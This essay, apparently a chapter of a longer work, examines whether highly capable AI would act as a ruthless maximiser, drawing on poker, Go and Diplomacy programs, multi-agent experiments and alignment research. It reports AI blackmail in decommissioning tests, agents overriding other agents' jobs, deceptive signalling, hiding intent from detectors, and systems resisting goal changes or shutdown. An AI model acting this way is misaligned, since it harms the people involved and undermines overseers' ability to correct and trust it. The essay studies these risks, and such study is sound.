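Chess players see the whole board, while poker players act without seeing each other's cards. In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five public ones. There are up to four rounds of betting. In each round, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the others must match the bet (*call*), raise it or give up the hand (*fold*).

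Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, beat elite professionals in 2019. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that the program worked out a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, it reviewed its decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added this difference, called *regret*, to a running total for that action.

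Suppose that in some situation folding would gain nothing, calling would lose 30 chips and raising would win 60, and that the program picks among the three with equal probability. Its average result is +10, so the regrets are −10 for folding, −40 for calling and +50 for raising. The program then raises more often. But its opponents are copies that learn too, and raising becomes less valuable as they get better at responding to it. The program therefore learns to bet heavily about as often as is profitable against opponents who have learned to expect it.

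This stage took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus refined the strategy by searching ahead, taking into account that any player might switch to folding, calling or raising more often. Before acting on its actual hand, it also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

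The main experiment lasted 10,000 hands over 12 days, with five professionals and one copy of Pluribus at the table. The big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was $100. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of about $4.80 a hand, with a standard error of $2.50. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against players of that standard.

Pluribus often made "donk bets", which means ending one round with a call and then opening the next with a bet, a move that professionals traditionally regarded as weak. But it also confirmed some conventional wisdom by gradually giving up *limping*, which means entering a hand by merely matching the big blind, except in the one seat where it costs less. Darren Elias, a professional who played against five copies of the program, thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random. People try to do this too, he said in AFP's *AI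 program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), but most can't do it consistently.

The most striking descriptions of computer poker are harder to verify. DW's *No human could do that* (2022) reports that players who lost $1.7 million to Pluribus found that "no human would ever bet like that", and that one of them compared it to an alien. The sum fits a 2017 match against Libratus, an earlier two-player program by Brown and Sandholm, rather than the 2019 Pluribus experiment, so the remarks may be about Libratus. DW's claim that Pluribus bet hundreds of times the value of the pot can't be right, because the pot started at $150 and nobody could bet more than $10,000, about 67 times as much.

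There is better evidence that Libratus made very large bets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes Brown's recollection that people would usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, while the program sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might then sit for five minutes, wondering whether the program had the best one. Good players had avoided such bets partly because bad players made them so often. Brown adds that the bets became much more popular in high-stakes poker after the match.

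### Claudico's huge bets for small pots

Claudico, a poker program that Carnegie Mellon University entered against four leading professionals in 2015, sometimes risked enormous sums to win very little. Doug Polk, one of the four, remarked that "betting $19,000 to win a $700 pot" is not something a person would do (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Sam Ganzfried, who helped build the program, confirms that it sometimes bet everything it had into a tiny pot. One of these bets, of about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700, was a bluff with a very weak hand.

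Claudico lost the match to the professionals by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about nine big blinds per hundred hands. The university called this a statistical tie. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%.

The huge bets were probably not the reason. Ganzfried's team removed many of them partway through because the program didn't sufficiently account for how its own cards changed what its opponent could be holding, so it chose poor hands for bluffing. But after the match Dong Kim, another of the professionals, said the players' own analysis showed that Claudico had been making a profit on these bets. Polk thought its biggest weakness was treating unfamiliar bets as nearby sizes it had studied. In one hand, this led it to calculate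 that it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of close to 10,000, and it folded a hand it should have played.

Very large bets can also be correct in theory. Ganzfried describes a simplified game in which one player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand and knows which it is, while the opponent doesn't. The pot is 1, and the informed player may bet up to *n*. The best strategy is to bet *n* with every winning hand and bluff with some losing ones.

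The right amount of bluffing makes the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. If the player bluffs with a fraction *b* of losing hands, a call wins 1 + *n* against a bluff and loses *n* against a winning hand, so the two balance when b × (1 + n) = n. This gives b = n/(n + 1). In the same way, the opponent should call with probability 1/(n + 1), so that a bluff earns nothing on average. The player's average winnings are then

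½ × (1 + n/(n + 1))

| Bet, as a multiple of the pot | Losing hands to bluff with | How often the opponent calls | Average winnings, in pots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bet | none | never | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.955 |
| 27, like Polk's example | 96% | 4% | 0.982 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.9999995 |

Increasing the bet from 27 times the pot to a million times the pot gains the player less than a fiftieth of a pot, but a maximiser would do it. The paperclip agent follows the same rule about small gains.

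Losing a bet did the poker program Claudico no lasting harm. The chips stood for no real money, and the organisers reset every stack to 20,000 at the start of each hand. A program that only maximised its average number of chips therefore had no extra reason to avoid losing them all. An AI that lost a comparable gamble in the real world might be switched off for good.

### AlphaGo's narrow wins

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at DeepMind, was not aggressive in the same way. Its most famous move, the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was original rather than violent and broke a convention about where to place a certain kind of stone. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led the project, recalling that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played safe moves that gave away points it could have kept. In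 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in one game, the smallest margin possible.

In Go, a half-point win counts as much as a large one. Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, estimates and optimises the probability of winning. Suppose a safe move gives a 95% chance of winning by one point and a 5% chance of losing by one, while a bold move gives an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 20% chance of losing by 20. A program that maximised its chance of winning would choose the safe move, whereas one that maximised its expected margin would choose the bold move, which has an expected margin of 12 points rather than 0.9.

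AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and a former world champion saw it as a daring attacker. The difference in style seems to come from the games and what counts as success in them, not from how capable or hostile the program is. The programs are therefore little evidence that skill itself makes a system aggressive.

This isn't entirely reassuring, because AlphaGo's quiet moves also maximised its chance of winning. It gave up points that had no value to it for a little more certainty, much as Soares's broom uses up spare water.

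### What games leave out

Chess, Go and two-player poker are *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so hurting the opponent's chances is the same as improving one's own. A program that captures a queen has no shared interests to consider, because the two players have none. In most situations outside games, the parties do share some interests. A company that ruins its suppliers, for example, may have nobody left to buy from.

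Brown and Sandholm explain that a two-player zero-sum game whose rules favour neither side always has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy belongs to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. With more players, or when the players' interests partly agree, this guarantee disappears. Each player may compute an equilibrium and still do badly because the others have chosen different ones. Pluribus won at a table of six without this guarantee, so good results are possible with more players, but they don't follow from the theory.

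The rules of a game are fixed as well. AlphaZero can't bribe Stockfish's programmers or cut off Stockfish's electricity, because it can only make legal chess moves. Game programs have never had the chance to use the methods that Omohundro feared, so not using them is no evidence of restraint. But their aggression consists entirely of moves that their opponents have agreed to face. Games have no bystanders, so this aggression isn't evidence of how a program would treat them either.

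Chess players can't skip a turn, so a chess program has to pick the least bad move even when every available move carries some risk. By contrast, the paperclip agent in the data-centre example could stay idle when it stood to lose more from discovery than it would gain from inspection.

Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers before the First World War, is a more realistic test, because players can gain by working together for a while. Dharna and colleagues report on two programs that Meta built for it in 2022, drawing on the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop one of them. Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk. In one game against Zijlstra, it took an Austrian home territory, then made several moves whose only tactical use was to signal friendship. Zijlstra started cooperating and left Austria a little exposed, and the program immediately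 launched "a crippling attack".

Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made its messages match its plans, partly because other players stop trusting anyone who lies often. When an honest message would have hurt its position, it sent none. On the next turn, it sometimes apologised for not having seen a message in time. This excuse worked well as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player.

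Neither program deceived people out of malice. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning favours strategies with high expected reward, while people give more weight to the worst that could happen. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying Diplodocus's risky German opening, but dislikes the risk of throwing away a good game. This supports the part of the analogy in which programs keep going where people hold back. Cicero's record also suggests that honesty can be useful to a maximiser that will meet the same people again, but only while honesty improves its results.

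### Do long plans pay as well in the world?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that in the real world, unlike in chess, superior calculation brings less and less advantage as plans reach further ahead. Better computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but for a distant date even the best model is little more accurate than the seasonal average. In their view, companies and countries are similarly chaotic, so a superhuman AI would be much more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive.

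As evidence, they pointed to Swedish army tests, in which men who became doctors or engineers tended to score higher than men who became chief executives or politicians. If raw mental ability mattered most for long-term strategy, they reasoned, the leaders should have scored highest. They also thought it was unfair to compare an AI with unaided people, because people would have their own AI tools for short tasks, such as checking software for security holes. An AI with long-term goals would have to beat people using those tools.

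One reader of their essay pointed out that the weather stays within limits, while wealth and technology can keep growing, so an advantage in acquiring them can accumulate even if nobody can predict the details. Another questioned the use of the test scores. If companies choose executives partly for charm or luck, the average executive will be less clever than the cleverest people available, even if extra intelligence helps at every level. Differences among people may also show little about a mind far outside the human range.

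A simpler objection is that an AI might not need a long plan. If it had an advantage at breaking into computers, it could make a short plan to do that and decide what to do next afterwards. Barak and Edelman expected AI to become very good at hacking, but they replied that people would also use AI for defence, so the outcome would depend on which side gained more.

They also noted that reinforcement learning had so far had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to teach language models mathematics and programming, according to Dharna and colleagues. A language model is an AI system that first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. However, the mathematics and programming tasks mostly have answers that someone can check fairly quickly, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to do best on tasks of that kind.

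Barak and Edelman seem right that success at chess is weak evidence that a system could run a country for ten years. This weakens the fifth premise, that the system would be able to get its way, more than it weakens the second, because an agent that could see only a week ahead would still act on any gain it could find within that week.

### When the players can share

Experiments with shared resources come closer to the situation in the danger argument. The simplest is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one standard version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

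Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which learning programs played this game repeatedly. Programs that treated each other as part of the environment learned to defect every time. Programs that considered how their actions would affect the other's learning learned *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating until the other player defects. But a follow-up in 2022 produced programs that learned to extort their opponents, so looking further ahead did not always make programs more cooperative.

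*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two learning agents collect apples in a small simulated world. An agent scores 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting another player earns no points, so the only possible benefit is having the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

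The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after a hit, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired much less when apples were plentiful. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were usually more aggressive, since the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

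This is a small working example of harm without malice. The agents learn to attack because it gets them more apples, even though attacking itself earns no points. The example also suggests a limit, because an agent that can't use any more of a resource has no reason to fight over it. That limit is less reassuring for a superintelligence, which, as Bostrom argues, might always find a use for more.

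Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks. In Gathering, the larger networks were more aggressive. The researchers explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. Cooperation is harder to learn in this game, and the larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability made the agents better at whichever strategy was harder to learn, whether fighting or teamwork. These agents were very simple, so it would be rash to use their behaviour to predict that of far more capable ones.

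Recent experiments often show a different problem, in which AI agents fail to take what is available. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other two, so the best possible total was eight. A shared record that the larger service had recently completed a job brought agents back to it, but sometimes all nine chose it and completed only six jobs because the other service was idle. If each agent had chosen the larger service with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

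*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each had an agent managing their computing jobs, and the agents shared one overnight budget that was too small for everybody. The agents could message each other and could cancel or shrink each other's jobs.

The teams used the budget badly. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when a single copy acted for everyone. Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. These agents did not behave like maximisers competing for every unit of a scarce resource. When Opus 5's agents failed to get an urgent clinic patient an appointment in time, it was often because they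 had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Some agents did grab resources. On average, GPT and Qwen models cancelled or drastically cut other agents' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. These counts rely on another language model's judgements, which the researchers did not check against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, so the interference may well have raised scores. Opus 5 had the same tools as the other models and still left other agents' jobs alone, which is hard to explain if every capable agent takes whatever improves its result.

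## Whether a highly capable AI would maximise in this way

The first premise of the danger argument is that a superintelligence would behave like a strict maximiser, although Opus 5 did not. A long-standing defence of this premise is that any other way of choosing exposes an agent to avoidable losses.

### Trading in circles

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with an apple and 10 pence. A trader offers a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with the same apple and 7 pence. After two more rounds it has the apple and 1 penny. Philosophers and economists call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

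No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give the banana a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. A maximiser with fixed utilities for the three items can't fall into this trap.

A mathematical result called a *representation theorem* extends the point to choices that involve chance. It shows that an agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions:

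- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or ranks them equally.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B when the chance is low enough.

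The fruit-trading agent violates transitivity. Omohundro sketched a general argument from cases like this, and Yudkowsky developed it. They argue that agents that violate the conditions are open to sure losses, and that a highly capable AI would not leave itself open to them, so it would meet the conditions and act as a maximiser.

### What the money pump leaves open

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues that this reasoning fails at every step. First, nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. The closest case involves an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same again to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for each penny.

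That gap gives little reassurance about superintelligence. An agent that would accept a fixed loss to reduce any risk, however small, would never stop checking, unlike the paperclip agent, which stopped after six checks.

Bales also doubts that a capable AI would avoid every money pump. Suppose a company board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so its preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's. Many company boards still vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the weakness seldom costs them much. To exploit it, somebody would have to know the board's preferences, want to profit from them and control the things being traded. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie, and consistent preferences don't protect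 anyone from that.

Making an AI's preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, and effort put into tidying up an AI's preferences could instead go into teaching it about the stock market. Bales still accepts that making AI competent will probably push it some way toward maximising, especially in common situations where others might exploit it. This matters because an approximate maximiser can still do harm, as Soares's broom did when it flooded the workshop.

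But even perfect consistency would be almost no help in predicting what an AI will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If the fruit trader most wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, then it got what it wanted for threepence. An AI that sat idle forever would maximise a function that assigns 1 to sitting idle and 0 to everything else. Predicting that an AI will gather resources requires some knowledge of which utility functions it is likely to have, and Bales suggests looking for clues in how developers build it.

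This last objection seems decisive against using the money pump to defend the first premise. The danger argument depends on the system maximising some result in the world, such as the number of paperclips, and a rule against circular trading doesn't make a system do that.

### Search and imitation

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, defends the premise by asking where ability comes from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) imagines an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent whole new sciences. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Random actions would essentially never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

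One way an AI could work is to have preferences about the future and search for actions that will fulfil them, roughly as game programs such as AlphaZero do. Byrnes calls this consequentialism and argues that it is ruthless unless programmers make a specific effort to prevent that, because the search looks for whatever scores highest, by any available means. If the goal is to make a person happy, the search may select drugging them by force. If programmers penalise lying, they in effect penalise the AI only when it gets caught.

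The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does what it predicts. Language models learn this way in their first stage of training, and Byrnes believes that nearly all their ability comes from it. Since most people are not ruthless, a system that imitates them isn't ruthless by default.

Byrnes nevertheless expects superintelligence to be ruthless, because he thinks an AI could not reach that level by imitation alone. People in 30,000 BC had much the same brains as people today, and their descendants invented science and industry without any outside teacher. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make comparable progress, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to sort the good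 ideas from the bad, or errors would pile up. In Byrnes's view, the sorting must ultimately depend on results, so the models would gradually become consequentialists. If language models can't learn this way, he expects developers to eventually turn to another kind of AI that can.

New evidence could undermine the claim about imitation more easily than the rest of the argument. One reader objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Byrnes replied that the amount of computing used for it matters less than whether it overwhelms what the model learned from people. Byrnes would definitely be confused if a system trained entirely by reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage, turned out not to be ruthless. Byrnes would probably also be confused by a decent system that had undergone so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no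 longer resembled any language.

### Whether human restraint could survive

People built a civilisation by searching for ways to get what they want, yet most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. Developers might find a way to do something similar with AI. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but nobody has found it yet.

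Several readers thought that learning to imitate people might already have made language models much less likely to maximise in this way. A model that has learned to act like a considerate person could also learn to plan like one. Considerate people set difficult goals that fit their values, and often notice when achieving a goal has betrayed those values. One reader put the chance of getting "nice AIs" this way above 50%, provided that developers keep training the model's character while it learns, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

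Byrnes answered that the early training would become diluted. Suppose it counts as one unit, and the model later learns *n* more units from pursuing results. The early training then makes up 1/(1 + *n*) of the total, which is less than 1% when *n* is 100. But if developers devote a tenth of all later training to character, the share that teaches restraint never falls below a tenth, however long training continues. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough, since the other nine tenths might teach the model to get around that restraint.

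The readers also disagreed with Byrnes about whether pretending to be decent is a good strategy. One argued that a person who secretly exploited friends would end up with few of them, because people read each other well, and developers can examine an AI far more closely than people can examine each other. Byrnes thinks keeping up a pretence is easy for anyone without a conscience, because people switch effortlessly between discussing a television character and the actor. A superintelligence could also work out what its overseers were looking for. Training an AI against a tool that detects bad intentions might teach it to hide them.

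Another reader questioned the link between maximising and ruthlessness. A planning system maximises its own evaluation of a plan, which could in principle reward keeping promises or being prudent. The reader added that a long enough search will tend to find plans that the system wrongly rates as prudent.

What customers want may also matter. Eric Drexler, who studies the future of technology, has suggested that superhuman ability could come from many narrow services, none of them a general agent. Byrnes expects developers to go beyond such services, because an AI that could invent and build new industries by itself would be worth a quadrillion dollars.

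Byrnes's argument is most convincing for a system that learns everything by pursuing results. It is weaker for one that starts by imitating people, because developers can choose what to mix into its later training, though how well that works is an empirical question.

### Understanding what an instruction leaves unsaid

Stuart Russell imagined giving a superintelligence the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, it gives everyone tumours within weeks, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried a version of this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was by then far from the best. Thorstad told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad then asked whether it would consider infecting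 everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

Thorstad argues that a badly specified goal is most dangerous when engineers have to write it as a simple formula, because a system that understands language and morality can fill in what the instruction leaves out. Systems can also learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad argues that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to make such a mistake, and that no known case is nearly as severe as the danger argument requires.

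One argument compares an AI to Thorstad, who would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A maximiser that gave enough weight to those things would not rob the bank either. The example therefore counts less against maximising than against the assumption that an AI would have no such concerns.

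However, the cancer test is weak evidence of what an AI would value. GPT-4o was describing an imaginary computer's behaviour and lost nothing by refusing. As Dung observed about ethics papers, a system can know what is right without being motivated to do it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of that gap. It reproduces a model's reasoning in a fictional test in which the model learns that a company is about to decommission it and that the employee responsible is having an affair. The model notes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decides that the stakes are high enough to go ahead. It recognised the norm but set it aside to pursue its assigned goal. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since named a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as a problem with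 its models.

### Breeding and natural selection

Some philosophers trace ruthlessness to evolution instead of intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that AI is evolving too, because companies and armies compete to have the best systems. He argues that this competition will favour selfish and deceptive systems. His argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. On this argument, AI meets the conditions because models vary, companies drop the unsuccessful ones, and new models resemble old ones.

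Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet these conditions too. Breeders decided which dogs would reproduce and mostly chose gentle, obedient ones. Selection tends to produce selfishness when no intelligent agent does the choosing. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. They don't take this to mean the systems are safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They would worry much more if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

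Commercial competition need not produce dangerous products either. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, points to airlines, which compete fiercely and have become much safer because passengers demand safety. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry adds that even rival armies want weapons that don't turn on their owners.

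Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more than natural selection, because people choose which behaviour scores well. But breeders can select only for "external and visible characters", as Darwin wrote in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, and trainers can similarly reward only what they notice. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky compares two rules that a question-answering AI might learn: to answer honestly, or to give whatever answer the human judge will believe. If the judge is right about 95 questions out of 100, the honest rule earns 95 good marks and the other earns 100. Training then favours deception, although nobody wanted it and the AI has no malice towards the judge.

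Boudry and Friederich object that in some stories about deceptive AI, the AI must already be selfish before it would hide its selfishness, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This objection works against Hendrycks but not against Karnofsky, whose example doesn't require the AI to be selfish at the start. His example also suggests a limit to the comparison with airlines, because passengers hear about crashes, whereas customers might not notice an AI that deceives them skilfully.

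Trainers also have less control over inherited traits than the comparison with breeding might suggest. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from a model's training data often fails to remove the behaviour. A Gemini model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test came largely from the older model that had written its training examples. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts eliminated the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could replace some of these analogies with measurements.

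Omohundro's chess robot has no evolutionary history, yet it resists being unplugged. Boudry and Friederich set this line of argument aside. Boudry briefly objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it rests on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". If Boudry and Friederich are right about domestication, one reason to expect ruthless AI becomes much weaker, but Byrnes's reason is unaffected.

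### Training a model to hold back

Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested how well developers can teach restraint. They used fictional situations that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a strong goal and a chance to pursue it through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model further on different texts and repeated the tests. They measured the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

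| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave good reasons helped much more. The advice texts worked as well as the largest set while using about one twenty-eighth as much material, even though in them a user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this revision,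 the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The model that learned from advice also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not bring the same improvement, so a developer who relied on that training could end up with a model that scored very well on the test but still misbehaved elsewhere. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

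These gains survived further reinforcement learning, which is relevant to Byrnes's worry about dilution. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training had also encouraged. A harder test would reward results over a long period in settings where ruthless shortcuts score well. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty scoring in settings that encouraged this.

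What a model learns from good examples also depends on what it was trained on before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that each described a different set of intended values, then gave both models identical training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. This fits the finding that reasons matter, since the same conduct can follow from many different principles.

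Evidence is mixed on how far trained restraint carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

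Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure, while a superintelligence would face situations that nobody had thought to test.

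Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model passes up an advantage, overseers will therefore find it harder to tell whether it did so to avoid causing harm or only because it expected to get caught.

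## Why resources and survival help with almost any goal

A strict maximiser is dangerous only if its goal gives it a reason to do dangerous things. Premise 3 of the danger argument is that almost any goal would give it a reason to seek resources and to survive, because both make it more likely to achieve that goal.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Most goals require physical and computing resources, and having more of them usually makes a better result possible. A system would protect its goals for a similar reason. On the website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagines someone altering the chess robot to play checkers as well. The robot would then play less chess, which is worse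 by its current standard, so it would resist the change.

Bostrom's 2012 list has five items and gives exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal | A copy with the same goal could carry on instead |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent with new goals would stop working toward the present ones | Others may trust it more if it changes them |
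| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | It can rely on expert advice, or learning takes too long |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Developing and learning the technology takes more than it saves |
| Resources | It can build more, run faster and defend itself better | Resources are expensive to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom considers keeping the same goals in a sense more basic than survival. The opposite seems true of people, but only because survival is usually one of their final goals. A software agent that could copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy.

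An agent may sometimes have reason to change even its final goals. If nobody trusts it, it may miss good deals, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Greater intelligence isn't always worth having. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has little need for much of its brain and digests part of it.

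Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis can help predict what agents will seek but not how they will pursue it, since a superintelligence might find methods that no person has thought of. It also does not specify how wide the range of goals and situations is.

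In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add having no rivals to the list of things that help with almost any goal. A second superintelligence could destroy the first or force it to share the universe's resources. The first would therefore want to stop people from building another, and might have to act early because it couldn't control when they succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", and accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people.

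### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

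Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Money is useful for most goals, as in Thorstad's bank example, and most people pursue some of it. But hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

Even an agent without scruples may not pursue something that would be useful to it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's goals, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, an AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by stopping to gather resources or make itself smarter, because that would delay the delivery.

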